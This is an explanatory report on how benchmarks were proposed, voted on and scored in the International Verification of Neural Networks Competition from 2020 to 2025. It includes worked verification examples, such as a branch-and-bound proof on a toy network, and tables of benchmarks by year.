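# Benchmark selection in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, 2020 to 2025

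## What does a neural network verifier have to prove in this competition?

Verifying a neural network means trying to prove that the trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in some set, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) is a yearly contest between verifiers, the software tools that attempt these proofs. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, write that it was founded in 2020 because the tools had become so numerous and specialised that practitioners could hardly tell which one to use. Participants, outside researchers and companies propose the problems, so the people who build the verifiers have a large say in what the verifiers have to do. Each verifier tries to solve the problems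 within a time limit.

The basic unit is an instance, which consists of one network, one property of that network, and one time limit. Related instances make up a benchmark. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, give the example of a benchmark with one classifier of handwritten digits and 100 images to check on it.

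### The question and its two answers

A property has two halves. The pre-condition φ limits the inputs under consideration, and the post-condition ψ fixes what the outputs must look like. For a network N, the verifier has to show that

for all x: if x satisfies φ, then N(x) satisfies ψ.

Verifiers usually attack this from the other end and look for a violation:

there is an x such that x satisfies φ and N(x) does not satisfy ψ.

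If such an x exists, the instance is SAT (satisfiable) and x is a counterexample. If none exists, the instance is UNSAT and the property holds, so UNSAT is the desired answer despite its name.

A verifier can prove SAT with a single counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for one using little compute. It starts somewhere in the allowed set, follows the network's gradient towards a violation, moves back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step leaves the set, and repeats from other starting points. Brix and colleagues point out that the property may still be false when PGD finds nothing. UNSAT is a claim about infinitely many inputs, so sampling cannot prove it. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, regard true but hard-to-prove properties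 as the more informative test of a verifier, because attacks like PGD often expose the false ones quickly. A verifier can also run out of time without reaching either answer.

For image classifiers the usual property is local robustness. The classifier gives every class a score and picks the class with the highest. Let x be an image, t its class and ε a small number. The network is locally robust at x if

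arg maxᵢ N(x′)ᵢ = t for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε,

where arg max picks out the highest-scoring class and the condition on the right means that no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. The allowed set is therefore a box around the image, with one side for each pixel value. At ε = 1/255, which one of the 2025 benchmarks uses, every colour value may move by a single step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A counterexample is any image in that box for which some other class scores at least as high as t.

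### Forty-five networks for avoiding a collision

Other properties don't involve small disturbances. The best-known set concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues turning advice. One version stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified avionics hardware, and its developers trained neural networks that could replace the table in under 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a verifier of the same name, used those networks as its case study.

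The advice depends on seven quantities. The developers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs: the distance ρ to the intruder, the angle θ to the intruder, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own, and the two speeds, v_own and v_int. Each has 300 ReLU neurons in 6 layers. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (COC), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, where a weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The network advises the option with the lowest score.

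Ten properties go with these networks. Property 3 covers an intruder that is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, a situation in which "clear of conflict" must not be the advice. With distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, it reads:

if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then N(x)_COC > minᵢ N(x)ᵢ.

The Reluplex verifier proved this for all 42 networks on which its developers tried it. It also found counterexamples on 35 networks to property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the intruder is distant and much slower. The developers considered these violations acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. So a SAT answer shows that a network breaks the property as written, but the written property can be stricter than necessary.

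The competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 instances. In 2025 each instance had a time limit of 116 seconds, so the whole set just fit under the six-hour cap on a benchmark.

### The two files behind an instance

Since 2021, verifiers have received each instance as two files and a time limit. The first file contains the network's operations, the order in which they feed each other, and the trained weights. It is in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a general format for trained networks. The second file states the property in a language called VNN-LIB. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) defend this separation because it lets verifiers work directly on the file that engineers deploy. They add that it has drawbacks, because ONNX does not formally define what its operations compute, and many verifiers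 reason about exact real numbers while the deployed network uses rounded ones.

A file in VNN-LIB 1.0, the version in use through 2025, is a short list of assertions. Variables starting with X stand for the network's inputs and those starting with Y for its outputs. The assertions describe a violation of the property, and the verifier must determine whether it can occur. For property 3, they would set limits on the five inputs and require the score for "clear of conflict" to be no greater than each of the other four. For local robustness, they would set a lower and an upper limit on every pixel value and require at least one wrong class to score as high as the right one. Whoever writes the file has to negate the desired property by hand, which *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) singles out as a source of mistakes.

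VNN-LIB 1.0 can only state conditions on the inputs and outputs of a single network with one input and one output. To compare two networks, or two runs of the same network, proposers had to build the comparison into the network file. Sources disagree about how much arithmetic the language allowed. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list linear arithmetic constraints among the things it could not express, but Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 offers the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0. The accounts may differ because version 1.0 never had a formal grammar and different tools accepted different dialects.

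### A proof small enough to do by hand

Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, use a toy network with two inputs, x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1, and two ReLU neurons. Its output is

y = −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The question is whether y can fall to −0.5 or below. The instance is SAT because the input (0.3, 0.7) gives −0.6. If the property is instead that y never exceeds 0.4, and this is true, trying inputs will not prove it.

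The crudest method passes ranges of values through the network. The first neuron's sum, 2x₁, lies between −2 and 2, so the neuron outputs between 0 and 2. The second neuron's sum, x₁ − x₂, lies between −2 and 1, so that neuron outputs between 0 and 1. Hence y is at most −0 + 1 = 1. This bound is correct but useless, because 1 is above 0.4. It combines an output of 0 from the first neuron with an output of 1 from the second, which cannot occur together. The second neuron outputs 1 only at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where the first outputs 2 and y is −1.

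Better methods keep track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. Suppose a ReLU's sum z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u. Its output never rises above the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l), and it never falls below αz, for any slope α from 0 to 1. For the toy network the upper line for the second neuron is (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/3 and the lower line for the first is 2αx₁, and together they give

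y ≤ −2αx₁ + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/3.

With α = 1/6 the x₁ terms cancel, leaving (2 − x₂)/3, which is at most 2/3. No other slope gives a smaller limit, but 2/3 is still too high. Computing limits layer by layer in this way is called bound propagation, and CROWN is the family of methods that does it with such lines. The competition tool α,β-CROWN, which its developers describe in the 2025 report, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the limits.

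So the verifier splits. The second neuron is the trouble, since its sum may be negative or positive, and that gives two cases:

- If x₁ ≤ x₂, the second neuron outputs 0, and y = −ReLU(2x₁), which is never above 0.
- If x₁ ≥ x₂, it outputs x₁ − x₂. Because x₂ is never negative, x₁ is not negative either, so the first neuron outputs exactly 2x₁ and y = −2x₁ + x₁ − x₂ = −x₁ − x₂, again never above 0.

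Both cases stay below 0.4, so the answer is UNSAT. The choice of which neuron to split matters even at this size. Splitting the first neuron instead settles the case x₁ ≤ 0, where y is always 0. In the case x₁ ≥ 0, the second neuron is still undecided and the line bound is 0.5, so the verifier has to split again.

This alternation is called branch and bound. The verifier bounds the problem, splits it where the bounds are inconclusive, and bounds the pieces, repeating until it proves every piece or finds a counterexample in one. According to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), most modern verifiers work this way. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) made the method fast by feeding each split condition back into the bound propagation, which runs on graphics processors. The method is complete, meaning that it always reaches an answer given enough time, because nothing is left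 to approximate once every undecided neuron has been split into cases.

A verifier can also split the input ranges. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, use the example of a small steering network whose output is ReLU(2x + 3y) − ReLU(x + y), for a distance x from 4 to 6 and an angle y from 1 to 5. The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 20. Bounding each ReLU separately gives an upper bound of 27 − 5 = 22, which is too loose. Halving the range of y gives bounds of 16 for the lower half and 20 for the upper, which proves the property. Splitting neurons would not help here because both ReLU inputs are always positive. The output therefore equals x + 2y, so a verifier that tracked how each ReLU depends on x and y would have found the upper bound of 16 without splitting the inputs.

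### Why size alone does not make a problem hard

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so the worst-case running time can grow exponentially with network size. But the worst case is a poor guide to particular instances, and the parameter count, the usual measure of network size, leaves out much of what determines whether a verifier will finish.

Whether a verifier can work by splitting input ranges depends largely on the effective input dimension, which is the number of inputs that may vary. Cutting each input's range into ten pieces gives 100 boxes for two inputs and 100,000 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, which a computer can work through. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with 3,072 values, the number of boxes is a 1 followed by 3,072 zeros. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) warns that input splitting becomes drastically less efficient as the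 number of inputs grows, and *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) splits only neurons for that reason. A large network can have fewer varying inputs than a small one. In the 2025 benchmarks, one set of image-generating networks has up to 68 million parameters and five varying inputs, while a pair of small vision transformers has under 80,000 parameters and 3,072 varying inputs.

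When a verifier works by splitting neurons, the difficulty depends on how many neurons the bounds leave undecided. In principle 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, but bounds fix most of them early. In the Reluplex experiments, splitting about a tenth of the neurons often decided all the rest. The number left undecided depends on the property as well as the network. Property 3, which covers a narrow head-on encounter, took Reluplex 52,080 splits over 42 networks, or about 1,240 each. Property 1, which covers distant intruders at any angle and heading, took 1.5 million splits over the 41 networks where Reluplex finished, or about 37,000 each, and it ran out of time on four more. The two sets of networks are nearly the same, and all the networks are the same size. Reluplex dates from 2017 and later tools are far faster, but the gap between the two properties comes from the region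 each one covers.

Troxell and colleagues build artificial instances in which network size does not determine difficulty. In one, the first layers map the whole input box to a single point, so the rest of the network can be arbitrarily large without changing the answer, and in exact arithmetic plain ranges are enough for the proof. In another, neurons come in pairs. Each neuron can be active or inactive, but at least one of the two is always active. Methods that treat each neuron separately miss this link, so their bounds are loose. Even for a fixed network, choosing ε just below the distance at which the class changes leaves the verifier almost no room for loose bounds.

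Training determines the weights, and through them how many neurons stay undecided. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) describes a training method that rewards neurons for staying on or staying off across the whole box. With this method, a verifier proved robustness for 46.3% of the instances on one architecture at ε = 0.2, more than 20 times the share for the next-best training method. Ordinary adversarial training, which shows the network attacked images, made networks more robust, but fewer proofs succeeded as ε grew, so a network can resist attack well and still be very hard to verify. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) compares six training methods on a fixed layout of seven layers with 200 neurons each. The method substantially affected how far separate verification queries could share part of a proof,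 which gets harder the more neurons are undecided in one query or another. One of the competition's own benchmarks, from the team behind the verifier CORA, also varies the training method. It trains one layout of seven layers with 250 neurons each on three image collections by three methods, two of which aim to make later proofs easier, and sets a short time limit.

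## Who proposes the benchmarks and who decides which are scored?

VNN-COMP follows a similar calendar each year. The organisers invite entries in February, participants settle the rules in spring, benchmark proposals come in between April and June, and teams submit their tools in mid-July. Rules, benchmarks and tool submissions each have a public discussion thread on GitHub. Researchers and companies that don't enter a tool can't get a benchmark scored on their own, because the endorsement rule of 2022 and the vote used since 2024 both require support from at least one competing team.

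### From agreed categories to a vote

In 2020 the participants agreed on three problem categories and the organisers declared no winner, so the choice did not affect any team's placing. In their review of the first three years, Brix, Müller and colleagues report that each team could propose one benchmark in 2021, with time limits totalling at most six hours. In 2022 each team could submit or endorse up to two, which let companies propose a benchmark without entering a tool.

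The 2022 line-up fits this rule. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) lists 12 scored benchmarks, but one of them, SRI ResNet A/B, is a pair that must have counted as two, because each benchmark is worth at most 100 points and the winner scored 1,274.9. Of the resulting 13, the teams behind the verifiers α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and MN-BaB proposed two each, as did Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, who develops the verifier nnenum. James Ferlez, the developer of FastBATLLNN, proposed one. The other four came from two companies, a Stony Brook researcher outside the nnenum team, and the OVAL team, which had competed in earlier years but not in 2022. These four presumably had endorsements, though Müller and colleagues don't name the endorsers.

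Two more benchmarks, ACAS Xu and Cifar2020, ran unscored that year. Cifar2020 combined two image classifiers from the 2020 contest with a larger one to measure the field's progress. These are also the only two benchmarks without a named proposer, which would make sense if a benchmark needed one to be scored.

The split is harder to explain in 2023. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023), in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, report 10 scored and 4 unscored benchmarks, and their rules contain no criterion for separating them. The results do rule out some obvious candidates. One of the unscored benchmarks was Carvana UNet, an image-segmentation task from the car maker Chongqing Changan Automobile, and α,β-CROWN was the only tool with any result on it. But α,β-CROWN was also the only tool with a result on ml4acopf, a power-grid benchmark that did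 count, so a shortage of capable tools can't have been enough to exclude a benchmark. Carvana UNet dated from the previous year, but so did five of the ten scored benchmarks. Its proposer had no tool in the contest, and neither did the aerospace company Collins Aerospace, whose benchmark counted. My best guess would be

 that the endorsement rule carried over in some form and no team used a slot on the four, but nothing in the 2023 rules confirms it.

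In 2024, a vote replaced the scored and unscored lists. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) describe the new rule in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least 50% of the tool participants vote for it. A benchmark with at least one vote but less than 50% goes into the extended track, and one with no votes goes unscored. Eight teams took part in 2024, so a benchmark needed four votes to enter the regular track. In 2025 eight teams submitted tools and one withdrew during the evaluation, but the threshold was four whether or not that team counted. The voters put 12 of 20 benchmarks into the regular track in 2024 and 16 of 25 in 2025. Every proposed benchmark got at least one vote in both years.

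The 2024 report by Brix and colleagues doesn't explain the change. A proposed benchmark with a single supporter is now scored, unlike the four left unscored in 2023. Only benchmarks that meet the 50% threshold can affect the main placings, though, because each report ranks tools on the regular track alone.

### What six hours buys

The proposer chooses the networks, the properties and the time limit for each instance. The main constraint is the six-hour cap introduced in 2021. Proposers usually use nearly all of it, but in very different ways.

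| Benchmark | What it checks | Instances | Limit for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | sentence classifiers | 1,080 | 20 s | 6 h |
| ACAS Xu | collision avoidance | 186 | 116 s | just under 6 h |
| SRI ResNet A | image classifier | 72 | 300 s | 6 h |
| Traffic Signs Recognition | road-sign classifiers | 45 | 480 s | 6 h |
| OVAL21 | image classifiers | 30 | 720 s | 6 h |

Under the cap, proposers must choose between many short problems and a few long ones, and they can't include any problem that needs a day of computing. Some ACAS Xu instances took days when researchers first tried them. Ferlez generated 240 networks for his benchmark, TLL Verify Bench, and the number used each year depends on the time limit.

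The number of instances does not affect a benchmark's weight. The tool with the most points on a benchmark receives a score of 100, and every other tool receives a score proportional to its points, so the 1,080 sentence problems count as much as 30 image problems would. Proposing a second benchmark, however, doubles the points available from a proposer's benchmarks.

The cap of six hours per benchmark also limits the cost of running a tool. In 2022 most of the rented machines on offer cost about three dollars an hour, so running one tool on one benchmark cost at most about 18 dollars. In 2025 there were 25 benchmarks, so running a tool on all of them could take up to 150 hours.

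Proposers also decide which candidate instances to leave out. The α,β-CROWN team, for example, dropped images from its CIFAR-100 benchmark when a basic form of its own method could verify them.

### Who the proposers are

Most benchmark descriptions in the yearly reports begin with a line naming the proposer. The table classifies the scored benchmarks using that line. It counts both tracks from 2024 on and treats SRI ResNet A/B as one benchmark.

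| Year | Scored | Teams with a tool that year | Earlier entrants | Other researchers | Companies | No proposer named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2023 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2024 | 20 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 2025 | 25 | 12 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 4 |

Competing teams supplied two-thirds of the benchmarks with a named proposer in each of the first three years. In 2025 they supplied 12 of 21. The gaps in the last column matter most for 2024, when five benchmarks had no named proposer. Kaulen and colleagues later attributed one of these, the object-detection benchmark Yolo, to the α,β-CROWN team. They attributed another, MetaRoom, which tests classifiers against small camera movements, to a group mostly from Carnegie Mellon University. ACAS Xu has no listed proposer in any year.

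Four of the seven competing teams proposed benchmarks in 2025, 12 in total. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven, the nnenum team three, and the CORA and NeuralSAT teams one each. The NNV, PyRAT and SobolBox teams proposed none.

The α,β-CROWN team's seven include four in the regular track:

- NN4Sys, on networks inside databases and video streaming, proposed with researchers at Northeastern University
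- CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet, two benchmarks of larger image classifiers
- SoundnessBench, which tests whether verifiers give wrong answers

The team's other three benchmarks, in the extended track, are Yolo, LSNC-ReLU (on the stability of neural controllers) and a benchmark of small vision transformers. The team had two scored benchmarks in each of 2022 and 2023, then five in 2024, or six with Yolo. The rules that the organisers printed for 2024 and 2025 do not include the limit of two per team, so they did not prevent the increase.

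Two earlier entrants proposed benchmarks in 2025: Ferlez, whose FastBATLLNN last competed in 2023, and the team behind Marabou, which last appeared in the 2024 results. Both benchmarks are in the regular track.

The "other researchers" are often close to the competition. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, who proposed SAT ReLU, is a co-author of the 2025 report. Changliu Liu, one of the proposers of the control benchmark cersyve, co-wrote the reports for 2022 and 2023. Linyi Li, one of the five people behind MetaRoom, co-led the α,β-CROWN team in 2023. That leaves three benchmarks in 2025 from researchers who appear neither among the report authors nor on a tool team in the reports since 2022:

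- ml4acopf, from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory
- Traffic Signs Recognition, from the West University of Timișoara
- safeNLP, from a group of four researchers who study the verification of language systems

Some of the people who run and document the contest also compete in it. Six of the 2025 report's eleven authors belong to teams that entered a tool that year, and Bak has co-written every report from 2022 to 2025 while also competing and proposing benchmarks. This overlap is fairly common in a small research field, and the authorship is public, but it means that most people who judge the benchmarks also have a tool to run on them.

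### Companies without a tool

The 2022 rule drew benchmark proposals from two companies. Changan's engineers argued that most benchmarks dealt with image classification, while autonomous driving also needs object detection and segmentation. They proposed Carvana UNet as a first step. Collins Aerospace proposed Collins RUL CNN, three networks that estimate the remaining working life of an aircraft component. The company said it wanted verification researchers and the aerospace industry to work together more closely, since certification authorities will need evidence that such networks behave correctly.

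Collins RUL CNN was scored every year from 2022 to 2025, and was in the regular track in 2024 and 2025. Carvana UNet was scored in 2022, ran unscored in 2023, and is missing from the 2024 and 2025 lists. Every benchmark proposed in those two years received a vote, so it seems nobody proposed Carvana UNet again.

One company appears as a proposer in 2025, compared with two in 2022, although the number of scored benchmarks has doubled. The true number of companies may be higher, because Collins Aerospace, another extended-track benchmark, and MalBeWare, a malware-classification benchmark in the regular track, have no descriptions. MathWorks, the company that makes the MATLAB software CORA and NNV need, helped pay for the contest's computing in 2025, together with CEA-List, the French research institute that develops PyRAT.

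### What a voter stands to gain

Tool teams vote on the benchmarks their own tools will be scored on. If a team's verifier can't handle the sine and cosine functions in ml4acopf, the team gets nothing from having that benchmark in the regular track, while each rival that can handle them may gain up to 100 points. Self-interest would lead the team to vote against it. A team whose tool runs on everything has the opposite interest, because every added benchmark is a chance to score. The α,β-CROWN and PyRAT teams attempted all the benchmarks in both 2024 and 2025, so neither had much to lose by voting for an unusual one.

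The number of tools with results on a benchmark in 2023, before the first vote, roughly predicted the outcome of that vote. All ten benchmarks scored in 2023 were on the 2024 list. The six that entered the regular track had results from between five and seven tools in 2023. The four that went to the extended track had results from one tool (ml4acopf), two (the vision transformers), four (Traffic Signs Recognition) and five (VGGNet16, a classifier with 138 million parameters).

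Nonlinear operations beyond the plain ReLU, such as softmax, sine or max pooling (which takes the largest of several values), were also more common in the extended track. In 2025, seven of the nine extended benchmarks used them, compared with four of the 16 regular benchmarks. Simplifying a benchmark did not guarantee a move to the regular track. The α,β-CROWN team replaced the sines and cosines of its 2024 stability benchmark with a small ReLU network in 2025, but the new version stayed in the extended track.

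Participation in 2025 is weaker evidence. According to the teams' descriptions, only the α,β-CROWN and PyRAT teams ran six of the nine extended benchmarks. But the NeuralSAT team entered all the regular-track benchmarks and no others, so a team may skip a benchmark because of how the vote went.

Teams may also vote for reasons other than self-interest. A benchmark that only one tool can read allows no comparison between tools, and the teams know best which problems are within reach. A vote against ml4acopf could reflect self-interest or this practical judgement. The VGGNet16 result favours practical judgement, since the benchmark missed the regular track even though five tools had run it. The best of them solved only 15 instances.

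As a group, competing teams do not seem to have favoured their own proposals. In 2024, seven of their ten benchmarks entered the regular track, against five of the other ten. In 2025, seven of their 12 did, against nine of the other 13. The reports don't show who voted for what, so a team may well have voted for its own benchmark, but it would have needed votes from three other teams to get it into the regular track. The extended track requires only one vote, and the printed rule doesn't bar a team from voting for its own proposal.

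The regular track also includes SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU, two benchmarks designed to catch verifiers that give wrong answers. A wrong answer loses 150 points, while a correct one earns 10, so teams that voted for these benchmarks risked losing points themselves. At least half the teams were willing to take that risk, though a team that trusts its own tool might vote for such a test because it expects its rivals to fail.

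Benchmarks tend to stay in the same track from year to year. All 20 benchmarks of 2024 returned in 2025, one of them in the revised form described above, and none changed track. The voting teams were mostly the same too, as six of the seven teams in the 2025 results had competed the year before.

Neither proposals nor votes have produced a fixed set of problems for comparing one year with the next. The Cifar2020 benchmark was included for that purpose in 2022, but it did not count toward the scores. The reports from 2022 to 2025 all list scored benchmarks for tracking yearly progress as an idea for future contests.

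## Which benchmarks were scored each year from 2020 to 2025?

The number of scored benchmarks grew from 5 in 2020 to 25 in 2025, with one dip in 2023. The last two columns compare each year's scored list with the previous year's.

| Year | Scored | Unscored | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5 | 0 | – | 5 |
| 2021 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2022 | 12 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 2023 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 2024 | 20 (12 regular, 8 extended) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
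| 2025 | 25 (16 regular, 9 extended) | 0 | 20 | 5 |

The 2020 contest had no winner, so "scored" in that row only means that teams ran the benchmark and reported results. The row for 2023 leaves out 13 benchmarks from 2022 that the organisers ran again but did not score.

Up to 2023, each new list left out more than half of the previous year's benchmarks. The 2024 and 2025 lists each kept every benchmark from the year before, so four-fifths of the 2025 benchmarks were at least a year old.

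### Five benchmarks in 2020

In their review of the first three years, Brix and colleagues sort the five benchmarks of 2020 into three categories by network type.

Two benchmarks, ACAS Xu and one that used MNIST, had fully connected ReLU networks, in which every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. MNIST is a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels.

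Another MNIST benchmark used fully connected networks with sigmoid and tanh neurons. These functions are smooth S-shaped curves, so a verifier can't split such a neuron into two exactly linear cases, as it can with a ReLU. Splitting the neuron's input range tightens the bounds, but some approximation error always remains.

The last two benchmarks used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. One used MNIST and the other used CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes.

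Four of the five benchmarks involved classifying small images, and three of those four used MNIST. The largest network had 855,600 parameters and the deepest had 8 layers. Most tools could not cover all five benchmarks. Only one of the eight teams took part in all three categories, and the average tool attempted three benchmarks. The teams ran their tools on their own machines, with 4 to 40 processors and 16 to 756 gigabytes of memory, so nobody could compare the running times fairly.

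The 2020 count of five probably groups benchmarks more broadly than the counts for later years. Later reports trace two sets of CIFAR-10 networks back to 2020. One is a pair of convolutional networks that the organisers reused in the unscored Cifar2020 benchmark, and the other is a dataset from the OVAL team, which later built the similar Oval21. The review may have counted both as its single CIFAR-10 benchmark.

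### Eight scored benchmarks in 2021

The 2021 contest was the first with common file formats, common hardware and a ranking. All participants met online on 1 June to agree on the rules and benchmarks. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) lists eight scored benchmarks and one unscored. The last column below shows how many of the twelve teams reported entering each benchmark.

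| Benchmark | Networks | Property | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 45 fully connected, ReLU | ten safety properties | 12 |
| MNIST FC | 3 fully connected, ReLU | robustness, ε = 0.03 and 0.05 | 10 |
| Eran | 2 fully connected, one ReLU and one sigmoid | robustness, ε = 0.015 and 0.012 | 8 |
| Verivital | 2 MNIST classifiers with pooling | robustness, ε from 0.004 to 0.04 | 7 |
| Marabou-cifar10 | 3 convolutional | never mistaken for one chosen class | 6 |
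| Oval21 | 3 convolutional | robustness, ε set for each image | 8 |
| Cifar10_resnet | 2 residual | robustness, ε = 2/255 and 1/255 | 5 |
| NN4Sys | 6 sparse, ReLU | bounded prediction error | 8 |

Several of these benchmarks focus on one feature of a network. The ERAN team wanted to see how the choice of neuron affects what a verifier can prove, so its benchmark pairs a ReLU network of 8 hidden layers with a sigmoid network of 6, each layer having 200 neurons. The comparison is loose because the depth and the ε also differ. The Verivital team wanted to include pooling layers, which shrink an image by replacing each small patch with its average or its largest value. Its network with average pooling was tested at ε = 0.02 and 0.04 with a time limit of five minutes, and the one with max pooling at only 0.004 with a limit of seven minutes.

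MNIST FC has three networks, with 2, 4 and 6 layers of 256 ReLU neurons, and all three date from the 2020 contest. The VeriNet team drew 15 images and checked each at two values of ε on each network, which makes 90 instances.

Marabou-cifar10 uses an easier property than ordinary local robustness. The verifier only has to show that the network never mistakes an image for one other class, the next one in the numbering, rather than for any of the nine wrong classes. The two values of ε, 0.012 and 0.024, are about 3 and 6 steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

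Oval21 tackles a problem with fixed values of ε, which can make some images trivial for every tool and others impossible. Its proposers ran two searches for each image. One search looked for the largest ε at which an attack still failed to find a counterexample, and the other for the smallest ε at which a simple bounding method could no longer prove robustness. Calling the smaller result ε_lb and the larger ε_ub, they then set

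ε = ⅓ ε_lb + ⅔ ε_ub,

which is two-thirds of the way up the range where neither cheap method settles the question. Each of the three networks gets ten images.

### The first residual networks

The α,β-CROWN team proposed cifar10_resnet, which introduced residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its input to its output. The team complained that many verifiers were "hard-coded to handle feedforward networks only", meaning networks in which each layer feeds only the next one. Such a verifier can't combine a block's input with its output. Five of the twelve teams entered this benchmark, the fewest of any in the table.

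The smaller network, ResNet-2B, has 6,244 ReLU neurons and the larger, ResNet-4B, has 14,436. The proposers measured the share of images that each network classified correctly under a PGD attack and the share that plain CROWN, without splitting, could prove robust. At ε = 2/255, these were 54.8% and 26.9% for ResNet-2B, and 61.4% and 0.24% for ResNet-4B. Because CROWN could prove so few images for the larger network, the proposers halved its ε, which raised the share proved to 23.3%. The benchmark used 48 images for the smaller network and 24 for the larger, all of which the networks had classified correctly under the attack. At five minutes per image, they fill the six hours exactly.

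### The first database-index networks

NN4Sys was the only scored benchmark of 2021 outside image classification and ACAS Xu. It tests learned database indexes, which replace the usual lookup structure with a neural network that predicts where the record for a given key is stored. Their weakness is that they can return any position for a key that isn't in the database. The property to verify limits how far the prediction may be from the correct position for every key in an interval.

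The original learned index had two stages, with a network in the first stage selecting which network to use in the second. Verifiers couldn't handle that switch, so the proposers merged both stages into one network with some hand-made layers. Most of the weights in the merged networks are zeros, and the ONNX format stored every one, which produced files of up to 336 megabytes that compress to under 2 megabytes.

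The largest network in the contest grew from 855,600 parameters in 2020 to 42 million in 2021, about 49 times as many. But the 2021 network has a single input and a single output, and eight teams entered its benchmark. The increase comes far more from how the proposers represented the network than from harder verification problems.

### The full list from 2021 to 2025

The table below lists every benchmark that ran in these five years, in order of first appearance. S means scored and U means unscored. R and E mean the regular and extended tracks of 2024 and 2025, which both count as scored.

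| Benchmark | Task and network type | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | aircraft collision avoidance; fully connected | S | U | S | R | R |
| NN4Sys | database indexing, later other software tasks; ReLU, later also sigmoid | S | S | S | R | R |
| MNIST FC | digits; fully connected | S | S | U | | |
| Oval21 | image classification; convolutional | S | S | U | | |
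| Cifar2020 | image classification; convolutional | U | U | U | | |
| Cifar10_resnet | image classification; residual | S | | | | |
| Eran | digits; ReLU and sigmoid | S | | | | |
| Marabou-cifar10 | image classification; convolutional | S | | | | |
| Verivital | digits; pooling layers | S | | | | |
| Carvana UNet | image segmentation; U-Net | | S | U | | |
| Cifar Bias Field | image classification; convolutional | | S | U | | |
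| Large ResNets | image classification; residual | | S | U | | |
| SRI ResNet A/B | image classification; residual | | S | U | | |
| RL Benchmarks | simulated control tasks; fully connected | | S | U | | |
| Reach Prob Density | where a moving system is likely to be; fully connected | | S | U | | |
| Collins RUL CNN | remaining life of aircraft parts; convolutional | | S | S | R | R |
| TLL Verify Bench | random networks; two-level lattice | | S | S | R | R |
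| VGGNet16 | image classification; convolutional, max pooling | | S | S | E | E |
| cGAN | image generation; convolutional and transformer | | | S | R | R |
| Dist Shift | distorted digits; fully connected, ReLU and sigmoid | | | S | R | R |
| Traffic Signs Recognition | road signs; weights of +1 or −1 | | | S | E | E |
| ViT | image classification; vision transformer | | | S | E | E |
| ml4acopf | power grid; ReLU, sine, cosine, sigmoid | | | S | E | E |
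| MetaRoom | image classification under camera movement; convolutional | | | U | R | R |
| Yolo | object detection; residual | | | U | E | E |
| CCTSDB | road-sign detection; residual | | | U | E | E |
| Collins Aerospace | object detection; residual | | | U | E | E |
| CIFAR100 | image classification; residual | | | | R | R |
| TinyImageNet | image classification; residual | | | | R | R |
| CORA | image classification; fully connected | | | | R | R |
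| LinearizeNN | steering a taxiing aircraft; mixed | | | | R | R |
| LSNC | stability of drone controllers; ReLU, sine, cosine | | | | E | E |
| safeNLP | sentence classification; fully connected | | | | R | R |
| SoundnessBench | synthetic test for wrong answers | | | | | R |
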